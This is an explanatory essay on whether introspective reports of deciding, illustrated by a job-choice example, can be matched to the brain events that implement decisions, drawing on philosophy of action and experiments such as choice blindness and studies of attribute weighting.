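# Introspecting one's own decisions and matching them to the brain events that implement them

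## What are decision events, credences and introspective reports?

Introspection is a way people learn about their own current or very recent states of mind. They use it to report that they have decided something, when they decided it and how confident they were. Whether these reports pick out particular events in the brain is a question for philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and researchers in these fields disagree about what a decision is.

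Suppose Marta has two job offers, one from a hospital and one from a start-up. On Friday she tells a friend, "I decided on Tuesday evening. I'm taking the start-up. I was about 70% sure." At some point Marta settled on the start-up and stopped deliberating. The event by which an agent settles on an option and ends deliberation about it is a decision event. Her 70% is a credence, an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much she values them. What she says on Friday is a report, made three days after the decision it describes. Some part of her brain activity may have been the implementing event, the physical event that plays the role of her decision.

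Belief can be all-or-nothing, as when someone simply believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, or it can come in degrees (*Formal Representations of Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Both kinds need a proposition. Suppose Marta is 70% sure that the start-up will survive for three years. Her 0.7 is a different quantity from the probability that she would pick the start-up. Platt, Dayan and colleagues make this distinction in *Neuronal Correlates of Decision Making*, where they use one probability for a state of the world, which also serves as the decision maker's degree of belief in it, and another for the decision maker's choosing a given option.

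They attach utilities to pairs, made up of what the agent does and how the world turns out to be. With some invented numbers, let a start-up that survives be worth 100 to Marta, a start-up that fails 20, and the hospital 70 whatever happens. Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability:

- start-up: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76
- hospital: 70

If Marta maximises expected utility, she takes the start-up job. If her credence that the start-up will survive were 0.6, the job would have an expected utility of 68 and she would take the hospital job instead. Her choice switches at a credence of 0.625. But a credence of 0.9, with a utility of just 80 for a surviving start-up, gives an expected utility of 74, and she again takes the start-up job. Someone who sees only which job she took therefore cannot work out her credence or her utilities. Her report, if accurate, adds information that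 this one choice does not provide.

### What counts as deciding

Marta may have wanted the start-up job for weeks before Tuesday, but wanting differs from deciding, and ordinary speakers distinguish the two quite sharply. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, gave 206 undergraduates short vignettes with the verb missing. When Beth needed money fast, "so she _____ to buy high-risk stock", 64% chose "decide". When the sentence instead mentioned her fear of losing money, 6% chose "decide" and 64% chose "want". The act is the same in both versions, but Beth's attitude is a result of her reasoning in the first and an input to it in the second. The two attitudes also differ in content, since people can want anything but can intend only their own actions. In a sample of news text, the content of verbs like "intend" and "decide" referred to the agent in 98% of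 cases, compared with 63% for verbs like "want" and "hope". Malle and Knobe studied how people classify these states and set aside what the states really are, but people use this same vocabulary when an experimenter asks what they decided.

In *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary for researchers on free will, Haggard, Mele and colleagues use "urge" to mean either wanting to do something or a conscious sensation that one is about to move. Direct stimulation of the brain can produce that sensation involuntarily, so a person can have it without having decided anything.

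An intention is closer to a decision, because someone who intends to do a thing is, at least for now, settled on doing it. But many intentions form without a decision. A person who unlocks her office every morning intends to unlock it today, but she never decided to, because she was never in doubt about it. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls an intention to do something now proximal and an intention to do something later distal. His examples in *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2019) are clicking a "save" button and flying to Brussels in three days. Marta's decision was distal. Most laboratory work on the timing of decisions concerns proximal ones, such as when to flex a wrist, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to distal ones.

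Finally, the bodily act, such as Marta's signing the contract on Thursday, is distinct from the decision event. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that deciding is a mental action in its own right and can occur without movement, as when someone decides to refrain. Usage of these terms varies. In the lexicon, "deciding what to do" and "choosing" can mean the same thing, but *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reserves "decision" for the private mental phenomenon and "choice" for something an onlooker can see. A decision event, as defined above, is the private mental phenomenon.

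Mele has the most precise account of what sort of private event a decision is. He holds that deciding to do something is a momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. Marta may deliberate for a week, but her deliberation leads up to the decision and is not part of it. Her intention starts at the moment she decides and continues from there. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) quotes Mele on this point: "The intention arises in that momentary intention-forming action, not after it." If he is right, there is an exact time at which Marta decided, whether or not anyone knows it.

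Many philosophers of action share the view, but it faces a difficulty, which Shepherd develops at length. An intention normally guides the action it belongs to. A basketball player who intends a hook shot, for example, has an idea of what a successful one would be. But before Marta decides on the start-up, she intends only to decide *what to do*, and an intention that open cannot steer her toward one job over the other. This may suggest that deciding is something that happens to her. Galen Strawson has called it a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to treating it as the automatic culmination of deliberating. Shepherd defends the view that deciding is something the agent does, and locates the agent's control in skilled deliberation and in how she directs her attention. The dispute matters more for interpreting Marta's report, because "I decided" sounds like a claim to have done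 something, than for dating the event, because an intention she acquired passively would also have a time of onset.

Neuroscientists tend to start from the process of deciding. For Platt and colleagues, a decision is a commitment to one of several options. The decision maker starts out uncommitted, with evidence and other factors bearing on all the alternatives, and the process ends when she commits to one. In the textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness*, the commitment may be to a proposition, an action or a plan, and it is provisional. It requires no behaviour, and the agent can change her mind. If Marta starts weighing the hospital again on Wednesday, she has reopened the question, but she did decide on Tuesday.

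The same chapter describes one of the field's best-known experiments, in which a monkey watches a field of dots, some of which drift left or right while the rest reappear at random places. When the display goes off, the monkey looks toward one of two targets to indicate the direction of drift. It may have committed to an answer well before then, but nothing it did in the meantime would show when. Platt and colleagues point out that behaviour reveals when the process ended only if a movement follows at once. Marta spoke three days after she settled on her choice, so her decision is much harder to date from behaviour than the monkey's.

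Mele and the neuroscientists describe slightly different things. Mele's decisions are always decisions to *do* something, whereas the neuroscientists also include deciding *that* the dots are drifting left, which the lexicon explicitly distinguishes from practical decision. Mele also treats decisions as actions of a person, while a commitment in the neuroscientists' sense could be made by a circuit the person knows nothing about. Neuroscientists also use "decision" sometimes for the whole process and sometimes for its end. Both accounts include a change from unsettled to settled, distinct from the deliberation before it and the behaviour after it. "Decision event" refers to this change.

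There may be no such sharp change. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* treats intending as a process spread out in time, whose phases are settling what to do, when to do it and whether to do it. Mele can reply that a spread-out process may still result in a momentary decision. That may be right, but only evidence can show whether one step stands out from the others.

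### Dating a state and dating an event

"About 70%" and "Tuesday evening" need different kinds of checking. A credence is a state, so it can last for days. Marta may have been at 0.7 from Sunday lunch, when she read the start-up's accounts, until she signed on Thursday, and she could correctly name any moment in that period as a time when she was 70% sure. A decision is an event that, on Mele's view, lasts only a moment, so nearly any time she names for it will be slightly off, and the interesting question is by how much.

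To check the credence, an investigator with a perfect brain scanner would need to know what state Marta was in at some time within the stretch. To check the decision, the investigator would need to find a change from being unsettled to being settled. Changes in credence are also events, and they are easy to mistake for decisions. On the numbers above, Marta favours the start-up once her credence passes 0.625. Suppose this happened on Sunday, while she was going over the accounts, but she went on deliberating for two more days. A brain signal that reliably marked Sunday's change would show when she came to favour the start-up, and anyone who took it for the decision would date the decision two days too early.

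### Reports and access

An introspective report is a statement an agent makes about its own current or very recent mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024) sets three minimal conditions on introspection: it must concern the mind, only one's own mind, and only what is going on now or within a narrow window around now. You may know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but you can't know this by introspection alone; at most you can introspect that you now have a vivid memory of it. Marta's remark on Friday doesn't qualify as an introspective report because she is remembering. If she had said "I've just decided" on Tuesday evening, that would have qualified. The narrow time window is one reason experimenters ask for reports straight after the act.

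Introspective access is a way of learning about one's own states that doesn't rely on observing one's behaviour and isn't available to others. Malle and Knobe begin with the example of Lisa, who wonders whether Brian has decided to propose to her or merely wishes to. She has to judge from his talks with friends, his diary and the glow on his face. Brian presumably has some other way of knowing. Theories of self-knowledge differ over what it is and whether it exists.

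A person can make an introspective report without having introspective access to what it describes. In a study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings seemed unaware of how much its position had influenced them, and denied the influence when the experimenters suggested it. In studies of this kind, people's explanations of their own behavior closely matched the guesses of outside observers, as one would expect if both groups relied on the same everyday psychology. These results are evidence about whether people know why they chose, but they do not show that the shoppers were wrong about which pair they had chosen or about having made a choice. Nisbett and Timothy Wilson allowed that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty.

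Even an honest report from someone paying close attention may be about something other than a decision. Mele took part in an experiment in which he had to flex his wrist whenever he felt like it, then report where a fast clock hand had been when he first became aware of an urge, decision or intention to flex. He noticed none of these, so he began silently saying "now!" just before each flex and reported the time of that instead. The silent "now!" may have expressed a decision, as he suggests, but it may also have come slightly after one or taken its place. The matching problem is to find which physical event, if any, an introspective report is about, and here it is hard to say even which *mental* event the report was about.

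A further complication is that reporting a decision can help to make it, which isn't true of most sensations. If Marta says "I'm taking the start-up" while still wavering, saying it may settle her decision. Her statement is then true, but she hasn't detected a state that was already there, which many philosophers hold introspection has to do.

### Dependence, identity and order

Whether Marta's report matches something in her brain is really three questions.

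Her report depends on the state it describes if she would have said something else had she not settled on the start-up, or had she settled on it on Sunday. If she would have said the same thing regardless, her report is no evidence of that state, even if it is true.

*Is the state that an introspective report describes the same thing as some physical event?* The claim that one particular mental event is one particular physical event is called token identity. Testing it also requires saying what makes a physical event the implementation of a decision. June Ku's proposal for working out what a brain values, in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, uses a function that maps brain states to decision states.

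*Did the events occur in the order the report implies?* "I decided, and then I called them" implies that the decision came before the call, and "since I decided, I care less about the money" implies that the decision came before a change in the speaker's utility function. In the laboratory, the events are often only fractions of a second apart, and *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the usual method of having people report the time of their intention is inaccurate.

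People easily confuse these questions. For example, the 2025 preprint on sensorimotor mechanisms argues that decisions cannot cause actions unless one accepts dualism, the view that the mind is non-physical. On its account, neural mechanisms cause both the decision and the action, and the correlation between the two makes the decision seem to cause the action. A spoken report is itself an action, so if the argument works, Marta's decision did not cause her to report it either. But this conclusion about dependence relies on an undefended answer to the question of identity, namely that the decision is something over and above the neural events. If her decision *is* one of those events, it causes whatever that event causes.

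Three versions of Marta's week show how the answers come apart.

In one case, she settles on the start-up at nine on Tuesday evening. This decision is an event in her brain, and the memory it leaves leads her to speak on Friday. She recalls deciding after her father rang, but he rang at ten. Dependence and identity therefore hold, although she misremembers the order of the decision and the call.

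In another, the offer expired at midnight on Tuesday. By Friday Marta remembers nothing about settling, and assumes that she must have left it to the last evening, as she would have assumed whenever she had decided. As it happens she did settle that evening, and her settling was a brain event. The order she implies is correct, and identity holds, but the date she gives does not depend on the decision at all. (That she decided *something* she may know perfectly well. Dependence can hold for one part of a report and fail for another.)

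In the last version, dualism is true, and Marta's decision is a non-physical event that her brain causes and that in turn affects what she says. If she had not decided, she would have said so, and events happened in the order she reports. The only condition not met is identity, because no brain event is her decision. Few neuroscientists would take this possibility seriously, but it shows that a reliable correlation between Marta's reports and a brain signal does not establish that the signal is her decision, because an experimenter would find the same correlation in this version.

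## How do people know what they have decided?

If Marta had said "I've just decided" on Tuesday evening, most people would have believed her, even though nobody with her would have seen anything happen. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of how she could know. These accounts matter for matching decisions to brain events because each gives her report a different cause, and the brain event that causes a report is an obvious candidate for what the report is about.

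*Mental imagery and the illusion of conscious will* (Rimkevičius, 2021) separates four things people can get wrong about a decision: whether they made one, when they made it, what they decided and why. Some of these errors are more serious than others. Suppose Marta believes she has decided which job to take. If she hasn't, she is also wrong about when she decided, what she decided and why. But she could have decided and be wrong only about her reasons, in which case she would still know which job she chose.

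### Monitoring

David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), described introspection as the brain scanning itself. On this view, Marta's decision causes a second state in her brain, the belief that she has decided, and her behaviour plays no part in this. Armstrong compared this with how people know where their limbs are without looking.

Since the decision and the belief are separate states, Marta could decide without noticing, or believe she had decided when she hadn't. We would expect such errors to resemble faults in an instrument, with no particular tendency to match what an onlooker would guess. We would also expect her awareness to lag behind her decision, because a monitor needs time to react. Shepherd's *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* explains that Mele counts a decision as conscious only if the agent is aware of making it for the whole of the brief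 time she is making it. By that standard, Marta's awareness would come slightly too late for her decision to be conscious, though she would still know what she had decided.

Some people find nothing to monitor when they introspect. Mele noticed no urge or decision before his wrist flexes, and Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, describes sceptics who find no experience of acting in themselves and doubt that anyone has one. Bayne replies that people may differ in this, as they do in mental imagery, and that such experiences may be faint. The lack of a noticeable experience is less of a problem for Armstrong's account, which requires only a reliable way of producing true beliefs. People usually know that their legs are crossed, for example, without any striking sensation of it.

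The more serious worry is that monitoring makes Marta a spectator of her own decision. She would learn of it much as she might learn that she had a fever, and could naturally say, "Apparently I've decided on the start-up. Let's see if I go." People occasionally talk like this, but usually when something has gone wrong.

### Looking at the jobs instead of the mind

Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that if you ask someone whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers the state of the world rather than her own mind. Richard Moran built an account of self-knowledge on this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When a friend asks Marta what she is going to do about the offers, she thinks about salaries and the start-up's accounts. If these considerations lead her to choose the start-up, she answers, "I'm taking the start-up." Moran holds that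 she can speak with authority because it is up to her to decide on such grounds, and that someone who could learn her own intentions only from evidence would be estranged from them.

In Alex Byrne's version, set out in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), people follow a rule: if you will do something, believe that you intend to do it. Marta moves from "I will work at the start-up", which is about the world, to "I intend to work at the start-up", which is about her mind. The rule needs a restriction, because Marta also believes that she will be exhausted in her first month but doesn't intend to be. Byrne therefore excludes beliefs about one's future that rest on the kind of evidence Marta has that she will be exhausted.

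Someone who says what she decided by going over her reasons again may reach a different answer from the one she reached earlier. If Marta settled on the start-up on Tuesday and a friend asks on Wednesday what she decided, she might review her reasons, find that they now favour the hospital, and sincerely give the wrong answer. She could also go wrong if she thinks the hospital is the wiser choice but has settled on the start-up anyway. Sometimes the reasons don't favour any option. A person in a laboratory has no more reason to flex her wrist now than half a second later, so she can't work out which moment she picked by weighing reasons. Byrne's rule avoids this last difficulty because it starts from "I will", but then it is unclear how Marta arrived at "I will" without evidence.

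### Knowing by deciding

One answer is that people know what they have decided by deciding it, with no further step of finding out. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that a person who is making up her mind is uncertain what she will do, and that deciding ends the uncertainty. On their view, her certainty rests on her reasons for acting, and she needs no evidence about herself.

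In a well-known example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the man did. Marta's "I'm taking the start-up" is like the shopping list.

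On this account, Marta can fail to carry out her decision, forget it or drift away from it without noticing. But she can't settle on the start-up while believing, at that moment, that she is settling on the hospital. An experimenter who found someone doing that would have a strong case against Anscombe.

But the account explains little about how Marta's knowledge gets from whatever settles the matter in her brain to whatever produces her speech. Some philosophers who consider settling a question central also distinguish it from saying the answer. According to the philosopher Tillmann Vierkant, Pamela Hieronymi treats settling a question as an evaluative activity, and an assertion as a way of finding out whether one has settled it. A person who says "I'll take it" to see whether she means it is doing something close to interpreting herself.

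### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks that people always learn of their decisions by interpretation. He holds that they interpret themselves with the mindreading system, his name for the set of mechanisms humans use to work out what other people think and want. They have better evidence in their own case because they can introspect their inner speech, mental images and some bodily feelings, but they cannot introspect their decisions. He told Scientific American that thoughts in the strict sense, including decisions, are not sensory experiences, and he wrote in a post for Oxford University Press that they "are never conscious".

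Knowing what we have decided doesn't feel like interpretation, but perhaps it wouldn't feel that way even if it were. Vierkant mentions the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison with chess experts, who feel that they directly see mate in three but are drawing on long practice at the relevant inferences.

Marta hadn't outwardly done anything on Tuesday evening, so it is harder to explain what she could have been interpreting. Rimkevičius proposes that people interpret internal behaviour, meaning mental simulations of outward behaviour. On his account, Marta silently says "the start-up", with some emphasis, pictures herself in the new office and concludes that she has decided. The imagery is not itself the decision, because a person can say "yes" in inner speech, imagine the consequences and then say "no" aloud. That person may even have settled on "no" beforehand and be trying out "yes"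 to make sure.

If Carruthers is right, people should make the same mistakes an onlooker would make with the same cues. They should claim to have made decisions they never made when the cues suggest they did, and deny real decisions when there is a convincing outside explanation for what they did. It would also be harder to match decisions to brain events. The immediate cause of Marta's report would be her silently saying "the start-up", so an experimenter who looked for the brain event that regularly precedes such reports might find the inner speech and mistake it for the decision.

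### Carruthers's argument

People might often interpret themselves and still have some other way of knowing their decisions. Carruthers argues that for decisions there is no other way:

1. A decision settles what to do. After it, no further reasoning about whether to act stands between it and the action.
2. The events people can introspect when they seem to decide, such as saying "I'll do it" inwardly, lead to action only through further reasoning.
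3. So these events are not decisions, and people can learn of their real decisions only by interpretation.

Suppose Marta silently says "I'll take it". On Carruthers's account, which draws on Keith Frankish's theory of fast unconscious and slow conscious thought, her words first lead her to believe unconsciously that she has decided. She also has a standing desire to do what she has decided to do. Further practical reasoning, also unconscious, combines the belief and the desire, and she forms an intention only at the end of it. Her silent words therefore help to cause the action, but they don't settle what she will do.

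*Must a decision end the reasoning?* Carruthers originally wrote that a decision produces motor instructions, which is too narrow. In Shepherd's counterexample, Jeff is listening to Jane at a party when he hears his name across the room. He decides to keep listening to her, and his decision directs his attention without any bodily movement. Marta's case requires another adjustment, because she reasoned a lot about contracts and start dates between Tuesday and Thursday. The premise has to rule out only further reasoning about *whether* to take the job. Read that way, it is plausible and fits the definition of a decision event as the end of deliberation.

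Shepherd suggests that if Carruthers's psychology is true, we might do better to revise the concept of deciding. Someone on the couch might consider getting up in five seconds and say to herself, "Sounds good." If this conscious assent raises the probability that her unconscious processes will form the intention to 0.9, the assent seems to control the outcome, and Shepherd would allow the whole process to count as a conscious decision. Carruthers would reply that the real decision happens when the intention forms, which is also Mele's view. Shepherd's revision is reasonable for everyday purposes, but it doesn't help much with matching decisions to brain events. There would still be two events, the assent and the forming of the intention, and someone would have to work out which of them Marta's report was about.

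*Does inner speech work only through further reasoning?* Shepherd doubts that the extra belief and desire are needed. An intention already disposes a person to act, so she doesn't need a further desire to do so. He also points out that Frankish introduced the belief and desire to explain intentions about the future, including how people plan around them and resist temptation, and did not discuss intentions to act immediately.

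This is a good reply for wrist flexes, but it is less helpful for Marta's decision, which was about the future and so is the kind Frankish had in mind. Vierkant also mentions the idea that people may treat what they tell themselves as a norm and want to live up to it, which would make the extra desire less mysterious. This is a plausible account of how inner speech could lead to action, but it is not evidence that inner speech always does so in this way.

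*Is there anything else to introspect?* Mele describes deciding as assenting to a plan of action, and denies that the assent is just a silent utterance. Marta's "I'll take it" might accompany her decision without being the decision itself. If so, she might be directly aware of the assent even if Carruthers is right about the words. To rule this out, Carruthers must also claim that the mindreading system receives nothing directly from the system that makes decisions. His main evidence for this is confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own minds.

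### Knowing why

People usually assume that they know why they act. Hohwy (2004), in *The Experience of Mental Causation*, counts this among the common-sense beliefs without which we would hardly recognise our idea of acting for a reason. The classic challenge to this assumption is Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study (1977), which asked people to say which of four identical pairs was of the best quality. As Shepherd recounts, people favoured the right-hand end by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

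This is good evidence that people can miss an influence on their choices. It is weaker evidence about any one shopper, because some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway and were right to deny that its position influenced them. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had been too sweeping, according to Wikipedia's article *Introspection illusion*.

Shepherd replies that a person can miss such an influence and still know what he decided. In his example, Dan has two children but only one ice cream sandwich. Dan tells himself that he will give it to the more deserving child, pictures his daughter's joy and gives it to her. He doesn't know that he is biased in her favour, and he may later invent a story about how much she deserved it. But he knows that he decided to give it to her and that the thought of her joy moved him.

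Vierkant thinks this reply is correct but leaves defenders of conscious decisions with a question to answer. If an influence that Dan knows nothing about can account for what he did, what did his conscious decision contribute?

Morris, Carlson and colleagues give a more favourable picture of what people know about their reasons in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They compared the reasons people gave with the pattern of their choices. For each of three studies they recruited 300 people, who made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Afterwards the participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute.

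The experimenters then fitted models to the choices to estimate the weight each person had really given to each attribute. In the fullest of these models, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ might be the size of a home and w₁ how much size matters to the person choosing. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.8 and kitchen quality 0.2 will take a large home with a poor kitchen over a small home with a good one. Researchers can estimate the weights from 100 such choices, without asking people what their weights are. This full model was the best fit for only 40% of participants, while the others used shortcuts. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full model, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about how they chose.

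Across the nine attributes, the average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had an easier task because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding such participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

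These figures surprised people in the field. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

A person could score well on this task without introspecting, by noticing what she had chosen. So Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer according to how accurately he or she described the participant's weights. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants did better even though they weren't paid for accuracy, so they probably had some information the observers lacked.

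It is less clear what that information was. Armstrong would say that they had monitored their own choosing. But as Evans and Moran would suggest, someone who wants to know how much she cared about size can also ask herself how much size matters in a home, and get the right answer without looking inward. Carruthers can point out that she had heard herself think "far too small" while choosing, and the observer hadn't. The comparison counts against the idea that people know their reasons *only* from their outward choices, but none of these accounts requires that idea. Morris and colleagues accept that other private knowledge could explain the advantage, though they found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. As a better test, they suggest changing how people choose with a subtle visual cue whose effect people couldn't guess, then seeing whether they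 can report the change. Researchers have also begun asking language models to describe what drives their choices, in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

People may do worse outside the laboratory. The participants saw the attributes in a table and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. His 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and only 12.9% listed first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random. Some of this mismatch may come from errors in the fitted weights, because simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that measuring one person's weights accurately takes a large number of choices, which is why they used 100.

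The weights describe a pattern over many choices, much as a utility function does, so a person could know them perfectly without knowing about any single decision event. Morris and colleagues also think people probably cannot introspect the finer workings of a choice, such as whether the evidence for an option leaks away as it builds up. If they are right, someone could describe her reasons very well and still be unable to tell a neuroscientist anything about how her brain reached a decision.

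### Knowing what

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their co-workers developed a test of whether people keep track of what they chose. In their 2005 experiment, the experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. But on some trials, he used sleight of hand to slide across a picture of the other woman instead. The participant picked it up and explained why she had chosen it.

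Most participants didn't notice the swap. As Rimkevičius reports, the reasons they gave were indistinguishable from the reasons people gave for faces they had really chosen. The researchers call this choice blindness, and have since found it with jam, tea, moral questions and voting intentions. Experimenters often can't prove that someone's explanation of a choice is false. Here it must be, at least as an account of why she chose that face, because she didn't choose it. Some people even change their later preferences to fit the choice they mistakenly think they made.

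In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) told participants to watch for swaps, and they still missed some. This makes it less likely that participants notice the swap but are too polite to mention it, or that they simply trust the experimenter. The effect must have limits, and Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) joke in *Preference Change Through Choice* that no psychological trickery could shift anyone's preference for cake over death.

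The participants may well have known what they had decided when they made the choice. They pointed to the face they preferred, and nothing suggests that they would have described their choice wrongly if asked at that moment. They made the mistake seconds later, while holding a photograph that was strong evidence of a different choice. Anscombe, and Hampshire and Hart, could attribute the mistake to memory, and Armstrong could say that the monitor worked but its output didn't last. The experiment still shows that a sincere report made seconds after a choice can be based on outward evidence instead of the choice, which is a problem for anyone trying to match such reports to brain events. Marta's report came three days later, although people are presumably better at remembering which job they took than which of two strangers they found more attractive.

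Another of Vogel's studies suggests that people do remember something about their original decision. Participants sometimes rejected the face they had really chosen when they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement. So they must have kept track of the movement as well as the face, and sometimes the movement mattered more to them. Apparently, people can think of their decision as choosing the face on the left as well as choosing a particular person.

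Vogel also scanned people's brains while they explained choices they had never made, and found activity in regions that people use to think about other people's minds. He takes this as support for the view that introspection is interpretation. But someone explaining a choice she never made has no choice to introspect, so she would have to make up her reasons whichever account is true of ordinary reports.

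### Knowing whether

Evidence that people are wrong about *whether* they decided would help Carruthers most, but it is harder to find. He cites an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999), in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenters together moved a cursor around a screen of small pictures. Both wore headphones, and the participant sometimes heard the name of a picture. On some trials the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop at that picture. The participant then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

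Participants gave an average rating of about 44 when they heard the word 30 seconds before a forced stop, and about 60 when they heard it five seconds before. Carruthers thinks they reasoned that they had just thought of a swan and the cursor had stopped at a swan, so they must have decided to stop there.

But Shepherd points out that participants' ratings averaged only 56 when they were free to stop the cursor themselves. They seem to have been unsure throughout, and someone who gives a rating near the middle of the scale is hardly claiming to have decided. Rimkevičius also reports an objection from the philosopher Sven Walter that participants often said they had wanted to stop at the picture they heard named, so they may really have intended the stop on some forced trials.

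Carruthers's other example is a study by Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), who asked people to choose which index finger to move after hearing the click of a magnetic stimulator. When the stimulation was over motor areas of the brain and people moved within 200 milliseconds, 80% of them moved the finger on the side opposite the stimulation. They were unaware of any influence. Those who took longer showed no bias.

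Carruthers says the experimenters caused the movement while the participants claimed to have decided on it. Shepherd replies that the stimulation biased the choice without fully controlling it, and that the published paper does not report what participants said about deciding. He also cites a later experiment by Luc Selen and colleagues (2012), in which people judged the direction of moving dots and their arm reflexes grew stronger as they came closer to an answer. Motor areas apparently receive information about a decision while it is still being made. Perhaps the stimulation tipped people into a decision they had almost reached, in which case they were right to think they had made one.

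Rimkevičius accepts much of this criticism and turns to newer experiments, in which people disown decisions. Jay Olson and colleagues (2016) had people lie in a broken brain scanner and choose a number from 0 to 100. They told some participants that the machine could read their thoughts, and others that it could influence their thoughts. People who believed the machine was influencing them reported less control over their choice. Some felt that it had put the number into their thoughts, or that they couldn't change the number. These reports fit Carruthers's account well, although feeling less in control of a choice is not quite the same as denying that one made it.

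In an experiment by Alexander Schlegel and colleagues (2015), participants held a stress ball in each hand while machines recorded the electrical activity of their brains and arm muscles. The experimenters hypnotized them and told them to squeeze a ball whenever a semicircle appeared on a screen. After waking them, the experimenters told them that the equipment needed calibrating from time to time and might make their forearms contract. The participants squeezed when the semicircles appeared, and most of them believed that the machine had caused the movement. Later, with the hypnotic instruction removed, they did the same task because the experimenters openly asked them to.

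Hypnosis may have blocked people's normal access to their decisions, as a reviewer suggested to Rimkevičius. He thinks this unlikely, partly because the recordings showed no significant difference in brain activity between the squeezes that people disowned and those they made on request. But the recordings could have missed a difference, and a squeeze that follows a hypnotic instruction may not involve a decision at all. If it does, these participants decided to squeeze without knowing it, and an experimenter with only the brain recordings could not have told which squeezes they would later disown.

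## What makes a brain event the implementation of a decision?

Whether the hypnotised participants *decided* to squeeze the ball depends partly on what a brain event has to do to count as a decision. One approach, from the theory of computation, is to describe deciding as a series of abstract steps, then look for a function that assigns one of those steps to each physical state of the brain. This function is called an implementation map. A brain may have many such maps, and philosophers disagree about what could make one of them correct.

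### Two routes to the same state

Let p be a physical state of the brain and f(p) the decision state that the map assigns to it. The brain's own workings take p to a next state, T(p). The algorithm has a rule, A, which takes each decision state to the next one. The map must satisfy

f(T(p)) = A(f(p)), for every p.

On the left, the brain takes its next step and f translates the result, while on the right, f translates the current brain state before the algorithm takes its next step. If the results ever differ, the algorithm misdescribes what the brain does in that case.

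Suppose a very small brain cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, then returns to 1, and the algorithm alternates between "deliberating" and "chosen". f sends the odd states to "deliberating" and the even states to "chosen". The brain moves from state 1 to state 2, which f translates as "chosen". Translating state 1 first gives "deliberating", and the algorithm's next step from there is also "chosen". The two orders also give matching results for the other three states.

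It might seem more natural to send 1 and 2 to "deliberating" and 3 and 4 to "chosen", so that a spell of deliberation comes before a spell of having chosen. But this map fails:

| Brain state | Brain steps, then translate | Translate, then algorithm steps | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deliberating | chosen | no |
| 2 | chosen | chosen | yes |
| 3 | chosen | deliberating | no |
| 4 | deliberating | deliberating | yes |

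The algorithm changes at every step, and on this map the brain would deliberate for two steps running. (It might fit a different algorithm, with a longer deliberation.)

Two labels can be assigned to four states in sixteen ways, but only two of these assignments satisfy the condition. Once state 1 has its label, the condition determines the other three. A brain with a cycle of three states would have no map, because state 1 would need both labels.

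The condition also allows the reverse map, with odd states as "chosen" and even states as "deliberating". On the original map, the brain decides when it passes from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, but on the reversed map it decides at different times, when it passes from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 1. The brain's dynamics fit both maps equally well, because the algorithm specifies only that "deliberating" and "chosen" alternate.

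Now suppose states 2 and 4 move the hand, and the algorithm specifies that the hand moves in "chosen" and stays still in "deliberating". The reversed map fails because it has the hand moving during deliberation, which leaves only the original map.

This relies on an assumption about timing, though. If a command takes one step to reach the hand, the brain must already have chosen in states 1 and 3, and the reversed map is the correct one. We can use a movement to identify the correct map only if we know the delay between deciding and moving, and many experiments on decisions are attempts to measure that delay.

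Inputs may be more useful, because new information should matter more before a decision than after it. Suppose a better offer changes what the hand does next if it arrives in state 1 but not if it arrives in state 2. Then the brain is still deliberating in state 1, however long the command takes. In real people, we would expect sensitivity to new information to drop after a decision but not vanish, since they can change their minds.

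### Rocks and walls

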